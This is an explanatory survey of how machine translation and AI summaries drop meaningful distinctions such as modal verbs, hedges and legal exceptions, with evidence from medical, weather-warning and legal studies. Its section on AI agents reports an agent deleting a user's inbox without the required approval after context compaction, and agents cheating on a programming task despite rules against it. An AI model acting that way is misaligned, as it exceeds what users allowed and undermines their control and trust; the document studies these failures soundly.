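Translation is *many-to-one* when different expressions in the source text are translated the same way. For example, an author may choose between "can" and "might" when the target language has one common expression that fits both. That expression appears often in a translation system's training data, so the system produces it in either case. The reader gets a fluent, acceptable sentence but cannot tell which word the author wrote.

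Cohn-Gordon and Goodman examined 500 pairs of English sentences, each pair made up of two sentences that a translation system had translated into the same German sentence. Sixteen pairs differed in a modal verb, as in "prospects for this year could be better" and "prospects for this year might be better". The German verb *können* covers both ability and possibility, which English can mark separately with "could" and "might". Another 54 pairs differed in tense, and 56 differed in a noun, such as "mystery" and "secret". Many pairs differed only in spelling or in ways that hardly affect the meaning, like "taken a decision" and "made a decision". The researchers built the collection by searching for merged pairs, so it shows what kinds of distinction disappear but not how often.

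Translation can merge distinctions that matter in a medicine leaflet. In an invented example, "this drug can cause bleeding" reports a known side effect, while "this drug might cause bleeding" reports a suspicion. "Das Mittel kann Blutungen verursachen" is an acceptable translation of either, so a German doctor could take the suspicion for an established fact even though the translator made no mistake.

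The opposite problem arises when the target language requires a distinction that the source text does not make. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the example of English "smart", which corresponds to four French forms, depending on gender and number. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024) gives the example of "date", the fruit, for which Farsi has several words. In medicine, a note might say that a patient's grandmother had breast cancer. Swedish has one everyday word for a mother's mother and another for a father's mother, so a Swedish translator would have to find out which is meant, write something clumsy, or guess, which would add a fact to the family history that nobody recorded.

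Cohn-Gordon and Goodman call the loss of distinctions "in theory, avoidable", because a language can usually express a distinction that it does not require. German has "möglicherweise" ("possibly"), for instance. Expressing the distinction takes extra words, however. *Position* (2026), which argues for keeping formal languages alongside natural ones, makes a similar point about vagueness: a translation may need extra words of clarification to leave open everything the original left open. Human translators often add such words, a practice called *explicitation*. *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation* (2023) describes a long-standing hypothesis that translations tend to be more explicit than comparable texts written directly in the language.

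A translator can preserve almost any single distinction by adding words, but a sentence that preserved all of them would be unreadable.

### Choosing a translation that leads back to the source text

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman's remedy is to prefer translations from which a listener could recover the original sentence. For a source sentence w and a candidate translation u, their method computes

score(u) = S(u | w) × L(w | u)^α

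S(u | w) is the probability that an ordinary translation model gives to the translation u of the original sentence w. L(w | u) is the probability that a second model, translating in the other direction, gives to w. The exponent α sets how much weight recoverability gets. At α = 0, recoverability has no effect and the system translates as usual.

The numbers below are invented. The source sentence is "this drug might cause bleeding", and the second candidate uses "möglicherweise".

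| Candidate | S | L | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das Mittel kann Blutungen verursachen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Das Mittel verursacht möglicherweise Blutungen | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first candidate is the more usual German, but it could also be a translation of "can cause", so its L is low. At α = 1, the explicit candidate scores higher. At α = 0.1, the value Cohn-Gordon and Goodman used, the ambiguous candidate does, because with such a small exponent L can change the ranking only when the candidates are already fairly close.

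Their program applied the idea one word at a time. At each step it took the two likeliest next words, completed the sentence with each, and checked which completed sentence led back more reliably to the source. They tested it on 750 sentences of English news. To avoid using the program to evaluate its own output, they translated the German back into English with Google Translate and compared the result with the original using BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100. The score rose from 43.35 with the ordinary system to 47.34 with theirs. Overlap between the German and a human translation also rose slightly, from 37.42 to 38.29, so the gain did not reduce ordinary translation quality. However, no human judged the outputs, and the researchers did not report how many modal verbs the method kept that the ordinary system lost.

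Making translations more distinct can also make them less accurate. An earlier version of the method, which had to be given the sentence to distinguish from the source, translated "he is wearing glasses" as "Er trägt jetzt eine Brille", adding "now", and "he wears glasses" as "Er hat eine Brille", which means "he has glasses". The two translations are distinct, but the second no longer states that he wears the glasses.

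Researchers have since used recoverability to train translation models. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that produces several translations of each sentence and then translates each one back several times. Training rewards the model according to how many short character sequences each back-translation shares with the original. This suits languages with few existing translations to learn from, but the reward hardly falls when a hedge such as "might" comes back as "can", because only a few characters in the sentence change.

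*Backtranslation*, translating the output back into the source language, can also hide a merged distinction. A system that translates "kann" back into English has to pick one meaning, and it may pick "might". An English-speaking doctor who compares the two English texts would then see no problem, although the German patient still has the ambiguous sentence.

### Telling a loss from a mistake

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinician's instruction that a patient "hold the kidney medicine" until after talking to a kidney specialist. In clinical English, to hold a medicine is to stop taking it for now. Google Translate's Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it, and its Spanish version told the patient to keep it. The reviewers rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

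Spanish and Chinese both have ordinary ways to say "stop taking", so the system could have avoided this error. The right response is to correct the verb. A translator's note explaining that "hold" has two meanings would leave the patient to choose between opposite actions. A note makes sense only when a competent translator could not keep the distinction without making the sentence clumsy or misleading. Dropped negations and wrong doses never meet that condition, because any language used in a hospital can express "not" and "5 mg".

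Leaving a term untranslated can be a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on where the reader will use it. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, asked a US hospital's professional translators to review machine translations. The Portuguese and Albanian translators repeatedly said the medication name should have stayed in English so that patients could identify the drug at the pharmacy. They also objected when a tool left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English, since patients might not know which doctor to call.

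Translation systems also get modal verbs wrong through plain error. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 systems on more than 5,000 German sentences, each designed to check one point of grammar. The systems made hardly any mistakes with negation, but they correctly translated only 23–28% of sentences with a modal verb in the pluperfect, the German tense for "had been able to" or "had had to", even though correct English translations existed. The systems are now old and the sentences were deliberately difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The results still show that a changed modal verb does not necessarily reflect a difference between languages.

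Sometimes the mistake is in the source text. One clinician in Khoong and colleagues' sample typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the translations described a patch or spot on the back. An English reader would have guessed the intended word. Since the translations were faithful to the source, neither a note for the patient nor a better translation of "stain" would help. The system should ask the clinician, who can answer quickly. It should also ask about "hold" if it cannot determine which meaning is intended.

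### Early tests on discharge instructions

Emergency departments give departing patients written instructions, often with details that standard leaflets don't cover. Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of these instructions (647 sentences) through Google Translate into Spanish and Chinese. Human translators put the results back into English, and two clinicians judged accuracy and potential harm, with a third settling disagreements. The Spanish was accurate for 92% of sentences and the Chinese for 81%. The clinicians saw potential for significant harm in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones.

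The 8% amounts to 50 Chinese sentences across 100 sets of instructions, or one for every two sets on average. The risk was higher for sentences about medication, where 6% of the Spanish and 16% of the Chinese translations were potentially harmful. Khoong and colleagues recommended giving patients the English text as well, with an automated warning that the translation might be inaccurate.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested more languages on a much smaller sample. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, each read 20 common instructions in their native language and explained them in English. A doctor or nurse practitioner on the research team then rated how serious any misunderstanding would be. The translations kept their meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi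 and 55% in Armenian. Only two volunteers read the Farsi instructions and two the Armenian, so the 95% confidence interval for Armenian runs from 38% to 71%.

Some of the errors were obvious. The Armenian translation of "You can take over the counter ibuprofen as needed for pain" replaced the ibuprofen with an anti-tank missile, so a patient would know that something had gone wrong. In the Chinese translation, an instruction to stop Coumadin, a blood thinner, became an instruction to stop eating soybean. This error is more dangerous because it sounds like plausible dietary advice, and the patient might keep taking the drug.

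### Newer systems, and how human translators compare

Those studies did not test human translators, who also make mistakes. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine translation directly. The study divided 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a specialised translation system rather than a general language model, each translated every section. Other professional translators then scored the results without knowing their source, and pediatricians decided the cases where the scorers were unsure of the clinical effect. The table gives the percentage with at least one error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

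| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Full sets, AI | Full sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

In Spanish, the AI system was about as safe as the professionals, and the difference between 24% and 12% of full sets was not statistically significant. In the other three languages, the AI system was far less safe. The professionals also made a potentially consequential error in more than half of the Chinese sets. A warning that machine translations may contain errors implies that human translations do not, which these figures do not support.

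The 52% for Chinese is a share of sections, while the 8% that Khoong and colleagues found earlier is a share of sentences, so the higher figure does not mean that machine translation had become worse. If each sentence independently had an 8% chance of a harmful error, a section of four sentences would have a 28% chance of containing at least one. Martos and colleagues also counted errors that would only delay care, and they relied mostly on translators, not clinicians, to judge the effect.

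General language models seem to do better, although most of the tests are small. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, using the public versions from September 2024, on four sets of instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One hospital translator per language judged quality and potential harm without knowing which tool produced each text. The average scores out of 5 were 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of two sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none.

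The translators classed none of ChatGPT-4's translations as harmful, but there were only 12. A tool that produced a harmful translation a fifth of the time would have about a 7% chance of producing none in 12. ChatGPT-4 did make mistakes that the translators did not class as harmful. In Albanian it left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", and all three tools mistranslated "reassuring", a word doctors use to say how worried a patient should be about a result.

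*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate and found both at least 90% accurate by sentence in Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Potentially harmful errors appeared in at most 6% of instruction sets.

The best result is for translation into Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real sets of instructions, which two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters then reviewed. Only one translation received a rating low enough to prompt a second look, because it rendered "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral". The team decided this was one of several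 acceptable terms. Automatically flagging that word would have been a false alarm, a warning about an output that lost nothing important.

Language-model translation into less widely used languages still lags in human evaluations. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and language-model translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Reviewers rated the human versions higher on average for both medical accuracy (4.53 against 4.18) and fluency (4.33 against 3.86).

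Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2). The models translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back. Average scores on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about as well as Spanish.

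No human judged harm in that study, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". A high score may also partly reflect literalness, because a more literal translation is easier to reverse. When the models translated professional translations back into English, the scores were 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5's own translations, and the model is unlikely to be that much better than the professionals. The leaflets were polished public documents that the models may have seen in training, whereas emergency instructions contain typing errors and abbreviations.

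These models are all older than the leading ones of December 2026. The evidence supports reasonable confidence in Spanish and much less in Somali, Armenian or Tetun, and clinicians are also less likely to find a colleague who can check the result in those three languages. Correction can be quick when someone is available. In *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), a study of discharge instructions, combining machine translation with human work took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for professional translation.

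### Weather warnings in Spanish

Translating a weather alert can obscure how urgent it is. In the United States, a tornado *watch* means that conditions could produce a tornado, and a *warning* means that one is happening or about to happen. The National Weather Service translated these as "vigilancia" and "aviso". In a survey of 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States, led by Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, the Spanish speakers understood the two levels less well.

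NOAA, the agency that runs the weather service, reports that Spanish speakers found "emergencia", "amenaza" and "alerta" the most urgent terms, and both official terms less urgent. "Aviso" is a literal translation of "warning", but Trujillo-Falcón compares it to advice from a parent. The translation is correct by a bilingual dictionary, so it might pass any automatic check that compares dictionary meanings.

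Inconsistent terminology made the problem worse. Meteorological Technology International's *Social science study identifies Spanish terminology improvements for tornado warnings* reports that the website of FEMA, the US emergency management agency, used "advertencia" as well as "vigilancia" for a watch, and "amenaza" as well as "aviso" for a warning. "Advertencia" is an ordinary Spanish word for a warning. Someone who learned the terms from one agency could misread the other's alerts.

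Trujillo-Falcón told AccuWeather in *How bilingual meteorologists are reshaping risk communication* that English speakers sometimes confuse the English terms too, and "watch" can sound like "watch out". Even so, the survey suggested a simple improvement, keeping "vigilancia" for a watch and using "alerta" for a warning. A translator's note would be a poor remedy because nobody should have to read one while a tornado approaches. An agency that issues the same few terms thousands of times can test the translations once and require every system to use them.

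### Likelihood terms in different languages

The IPCC's likelihood scale poses a similar problem for climate reports. A translated report can give its word for "likely" the scale's definition, but a reader who has not seen that definition, or who reads only an AI system's summary, will rely on the word's usual meaning in that language.

Those everyday meanings may differ between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied hedges, though not the IPCC's terms, in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to factual questions at four levels of confidence, and seven to ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest probability each wording suggested. The ratings differed significantly between languages at every level. Italian and Hindi speakers gave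 higher probabilities than most others to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to the most confident answers.

Averaged over all the expressions, the range was 39–61% in English, 47–69% in Italian and 34–60% in Japanese. Each range is more than 20 percentage points wide, so even within one language a hedge does not convey a single number. The languages differed most at the extremes, where climate and medical reports often make their most important claims.

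Part of the difference may come from the wordings rather than the readers. Speakers of each language rated answers written in that language, not exact translations of the same hedges, and the model may have written stronger hedges in Italian. The groups were also small. The study therefore supports the idea that a hedge can change strength in translation, but it does not show how much the strength changes for a particular pair of words, such as "likely" and its Japanese equivalent.

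If the source text uses a published scale, the translation can avoid the problem by printing the percentage range beside the word, as in "likely (66–100%)". Percentages mean the same in every language, though some readers interpret them better than others. Most medical hedges have no agreed value, so a translator who put a number on "possibly an embolism" would add precision that the radiologist never expressed.

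## Duties, permissions and exceptions in legal and regulatory text

A legal rule sets out what someone must, may or must not do, and under which conditions. Short words such as "shall", "only" and "unless" express much of this. If a summary of a lease leaves out an "unless", the reader may pay a bill that the other party owes.

The evidence is much more limited for legal text than for medical text. Few researchers have counted how often a language model drops a condition, or turns a permission into a duty, when it shortens a legal text. Most figures come from related tasks, such as answering questions about statutes or finding clauses in contracts.

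### Modal verbs with fixed meanings

Some organisations give modal verbs fixed meanings, much as GRADE and the IPCC do with hedges. Bradner (1997) defined them for internet technical standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, usually called RFC 2119. ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for products and industrial processes, use different definitions. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011) gives the rule for "shall" and "must", and the Linux Foundation's *Chapter 4. Definitions* reproduces an older ISO/IEC list that includes the other verbs.

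| Verb | Internet standards (RFC 2119) | ISO and IEC standards |
|---|---|---|
| must | Absolute requirement | Writers may not use it in place of "shall" |
| shall | Same as "must" | Requirement |
| should | Recommendation that a reader may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences | Recommendation |
| may | Truly optional | Permission |
| can | Not defined | Ability or possibility |

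Replacing "shall" with "must" is harmless in an internet standard but can mislead in an ISO standard, because ISO and IEC avoid "must" so that readers do not confuse a standard's own requirements with legal duties. Under RFC 8174, a 2017 update to the internet definitions, these words have their special meanings only when written in capitals, so changing "MUST" to "must" loses the signal, just as removing the italics does in an IPCC report.

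"May not" is easier to misread. ISO/IEC later adopted it in place of "need not" as the negative form of permission. Under that convention, "the operator may not wear gloves" means that gloves are optional, but most readers would read it as a ban.

### The dispute over "shall"

Statutes and contracts have no such shared list, and lawyers have argued about "shall" for decades. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the US Supreme Court said that "shall" generally means "must" but that legal writers sometimes use it for "should", "will" or even "may". Advocates of plain language would replace it with "must". Some contract-drafting specialists would keep it only for imposing a duty on the party that is the subject of the sentence.

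"Shall" has proved hard to replace in the US federal rules of civil procedure. The committee that maintains the rules removed the word throughout in 2007. In the rule on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial, it changed "shall" to "should". It restored "shall" to that rule in 2010, explaining that the word had acquired significance over many decades and that neither "must" nor "should" was a suitable substitute. A language model that modernises a statute makes the same kind of choice when it replaces "shall", usually without flagging the change.

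### Who owes what to whom

The following clause is invented:

> The Tenant shall pay for Repairs unless the Tenant reported the fault in writing and the Landlord did not respond within 14 days. The Landlord shall pay for all work that the Tenant does not have to pay for. "Repairs" means work to put right damage that the Tenant caused.

A language model summarises it for the tenant:

> The tenant must pay for repairs.

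If the boiler fails from old age, the landlord pays under the lease, because "Repairs" covers only damage that the tenant caused. The summary omits this definition and uses the word in its ordinary sense, so the tenant appears to owe the money. If the tenant cracks a pipe, reports it in writing and hears nothing for a month, the landlord also pays under the lease. The summary omits this exception, so the tenant again appears to owe the money. In a real contract, the definition may be thirty pages away from the clause, and a model that receives only the clause cannot apply the definition.

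To catch such reversals, a checker needs to know who has each duty as well as which verb the text uses. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, labelled 7,092 sentences from 23 leases in this way. For each party that a sentence mentions, the labels record whether it expresses

- an obligation or the absence of one,
- an entitlement or the absence of one,
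- a permission, or
- a prohibition.

"Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is therefore an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. The annotators also marked the *triggers*, the words that create each duty or right. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the triggers, and it expressed entitlements and the absence of duties as well as obligations. About a fifth of the triggers contained no modal verb, as in "Tenant agrees to pay". "May not" was among the most common ways to express a prohibition, which is the opposite of its use in ISO standards.

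A program could label the source text and the output in this way and compare the labels. Searching for modal verbs alone would miss a fifth of the triggers, and language models may also rely too much on modal wording. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), GPT-4o judged that 6% of the sentences in one set expressed an obligation when they contained no modal expression, 99% when they contained one, and 89% when they contained a negated one.

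### Contracts and insurance policies

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing legal simplification. GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Canada, and five law students scored how well each result preserved the *legal meaning*. The paper defines this as how well the text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law, and distinguishes it from ordinary meaning because everyday synonyms can differ in law. In Quebec, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so swapping the two words could change what a policy covers.

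The five students first put each simplification into one of three bands (accurate, imprecise or plainly wrong), then subtracted a point for every error, such as an invented fact or an omitted coverage limit. Their scores matched only 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.10. Two students were consistently stricter than the others. The study therefore gives no firm error rate, and a single lawyer's approval of a simplified policy is weak evidence that the simplification is safe.

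Sancheti and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.65 on the types of duty and right. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one for the ten-point scale, because such a scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice of labels, and Sancheti's annotators had passed a qualifying test. Still, people probably find it easier to agree on whether a sentence obliges the tenant to pay than on whether a rewrite preserves the sentence's legal meaning. Narrower questions like the first therefore look like a better basis for a flag.

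Omitting a whole clause is easier to measure. *ContractEval* (2025) reports how often models wrongly answered that a contract had no clause on a topic. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1, but over 30% for one version of the small Qwen3 8B. Gemma 3 4B never made this mistake, but a model that always quotes a clause, relevant or not, would also score zero.

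Evidence on changed modal verbs consists mostly of examples. Dewri (2025) warns in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* that models can turn "might" into "will" and leave out exceptions. In one of Dewri's tests, GPT-4o read a privacy policy that only let users edit their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it answered "yes" when asked whether a user could opt out of data collection. When asked whether the organisation would honour a request to erase data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the model again said yes and did not mention the law's exceptions. It described them once Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", so it had the information but had left it out.

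In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model translating legal rules into formal logic turned a permission into a duty. The source text allowed a company to close a complaint if the consumer consented, and the model's version required it to do so. The error came from an early prompt and did not recur with later ones. By contrast, when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories from 150 prompts for *The Deontic Gap* (2026), both used words of obligation far less often than human writers did. Stories are a poor guide to contracts, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether models add or remove duties more often when they summarise contracts.

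Models also leave out exceptions when they draft contracts from scratch. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) lists generated clauses that exclude all liability without an exception for fraud, and others that ban reverse engineering without allowing lawful research. A summary of such a contract could be faithful and still lack these exceptions, because the contract itself omits them.

A company can be held liable for publishing a wrong account of a rule. Beauchemin and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about reduced fares for bereaved travellers.

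### Statutes and court decisions

Governments have started using AI to shorten their laws. Ohio says it used an AI tool to eliminate five million words, a third of its code, according to *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025). To test how well models understand such text, the researchers built 3,700 questions from a comparison of unemployment insurance laws that US government lawyers update every year. They gave the models relevant passages of state law, and the best of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 68% correctly.

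In one of its mistakes, the AI model dropped a qualifier. Under both Colorado's law and the federal model law, someone counts as an employer after employing a person on 20 days in a year, each in a different week. The AI model gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal law, as if the rules differed. Without the condition about different weeks, a shop that hired one assistant for a single busy month would wrongly seem to meet Colorado's test.

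Later systems do better. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that a search system built around the structure of statutes reached 83% on the same set of questions. The researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that the government lawyers had missed many valid provisions, which raised the figure to 92%. Both percentages measure whether a system finds and classifies provisions correctly, not whether a simplified version of those provisions keeps their exceptions.

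*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists "exception omission" among 27 kinds of error that models make on tasks in Chinese law. In one common setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one of the 27 errors in 89% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 91%. These percentages would be far lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept multiple-choice items only if six other models had failed them on every try. The percentages also do not show how often the models omitted an exception.

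Summaries of court cases tend to lose the terms that bind the parties afterwards. *Gavel* (2026) used a checklist of 26 items to score summaries of legal cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. A settlement sets out who has to do what and for how long, so a reader of these summaries would learn little about how the dispute ended. Across the models, too little detail was much more common than too much, with median rates of 76.5% and 26.5%.

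A second model used to check a summary may not detect omissions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a summary of a South Korean Supreme Court decision that correctly reported that a contract was void but omitted the court's reasoning and the fact that the plaintiff's filing remained valid. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, but the legal expert rejected it.

### Consent forms, medicines and safety notices

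Consent forms are both medical and legal documents, since a patient who signs one accepts the risks it describes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* reports a test in which ChatGPT-4o simplified liver surgery forms from seven South Korean institutions. Two measures of readability improved substantially. But seven liver surgery specialists gave the simplified versions lower scores for the description of risks and for overall impression, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*.

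*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent information that DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital with the doctors' own versions. The model wrote from patient data rather than simplifying an existing form. Three specialists who did not know who wrote each text rated the model's versions higher overall (median 60 against 50). However, 27.1% of the model's versions contained invented information, compared with none of the doctors'. The two sets of texts did not differ significantly in omissions.

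*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbot answers with a reference set of facts. A typical answer covered 61.1% of the relevant information from Copilot and 73.8% from Gemini. Both chatbots' answers were least complete on the question about precautions, although their statements there were the most accurate. A patient who checked every sentence and found no errors could still miss a precaution.

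The chatbots were answering questions, so these figures do not measure what happens when a model shortens an official medicine label. There appear to be no published error rates for product recalls and other safety notices.

### Legal translation and police searches

Most published legal text in India is in English, which only about 10% of the population reads comfortably. *MILPaC* (Mahapatra, Datta and colleagues, 2023) contains 17,853 pairs of matching legal passages in English and nine Indian languages for testing translation systems. Google's and Microsoft's commercial systems and IndicTrans, an academic one, performed best. Law students also judged some of the translations and identified frequent errors. The automatic scores agreed well with the students' scores for Hindi but only weakly for most of the other languages, so a high automatic score in those languages was weak evidence that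 a lawyer would accept the translation. All these systems are now old, and few comparable tests of legal translation cover recent language models.

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a professional interpreter's collection of cases, recounts two US rulings that show the effect a small change in meaning can have. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. It produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?". The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court held that the driver had not clearly consented and excluded the drugs from evidence.

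Spanish has a verb for searching a vehicle, "registrar", so this error was avoidable, like the mistranslation of "hold the kidney medicine". The driver could not tell that the translation had changed the question.

In *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021), a Pennsylvania appeals court likewise upheld the exclusion of evidence from a search for which an officer had sought consent through Google Translate. The officer had professional translations of consent forms in his car but did not use them. As with tornado warnings, a sentence that officials use repeatedly is better translated once and tested. Both stops took place before 2019, so they do not show how accurate current systems are.

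### When the reader is an AI agent

The reader of a shortened text is increasingly another AI system. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so a long session must eventually be shortened. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual method, *compaction*, in which a language model summarises the whole conversation and the agent then works from the summary instead of the original. If the summary omits a user's restriction, the agent continues as if the user had never given it.

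In February 2026, an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2026). Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue said the agent "lost my original instruction" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left out the restriction, and in two of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

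Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different restrictions and preferences, one at a time, into long conversations. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 81%, for 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and put each instruction at the start of a long, often unrelated conversation, whereas users in the real sessions were giving instructions about the work they were doing.

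Results varied widely around the 81% average, depending on the kind of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions, though not correctly. An agent can also work out what it was building from its saved files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may be recorded only in the conversation.

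Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of these rules and the tenth dropped 1.93. Averaged over all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although they were prompted to keep constraints. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain the cheating in these tests.

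OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The warning does not identify which instruction was lost, so the user would have to reread the conversation to find out.

Wang and colleagues tried storing the restrictions in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, copied any restrictions into the list and attached it to each summary. The list captured 90–95% of the restrictions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The compliance test had two possible answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. A visible list would also let the user check which restrictions the agent still has, but it would not guarantee that the agent obeys them. In the inbox experiment, repeating the restriction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

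## What faithfulness metrics measure and what they miss

No hospital or agency can have an expert check every AI-written summary or translation against its source. Researchers instead use *metrics*, programs that compare two texts and return a score. Developers built most metrics to rank systems by average quality, which is easier than detecting a single missing word in one output.

Some metrics compare the output with the source text. Others compare it with a *reference*, a translation or summary that a person has written for comparison. New discharge letters have no reference, so a hospital can use reference-based metrics to help choose a system but not to check the system's output for those letters.

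### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, long-established metrics for translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases that two texts share. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's words and phrases that appear in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Researchers mostly use ROUGE for recall, the share of the reference's words and phrases that appear in the output.

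Suppose the reference is "the scan may show a clot", in a report about a suspected embolism. Two systems produce these outputs:

| Output | Shared words | Shared two-word phrases | BLEU (one- and two-word phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the scan does show a clot | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 |
| the scan possibly reveals an embolus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the two before it, so the upper score is √(5/6 × 3/5). The false output scores almost three times as high as the faithful one because it copies everything except the word that matters.

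The longer the text, the smaller the share of words this error changes. Changing one "may" to "does" in a 572-word document, the average length in Du and colleagues' study, alters less than 0.2% of the words.

### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. A language model converts each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with related meanings usually get similar lists. BERTScore then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text. For a reference with n words x and an output with m words y,

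recall = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

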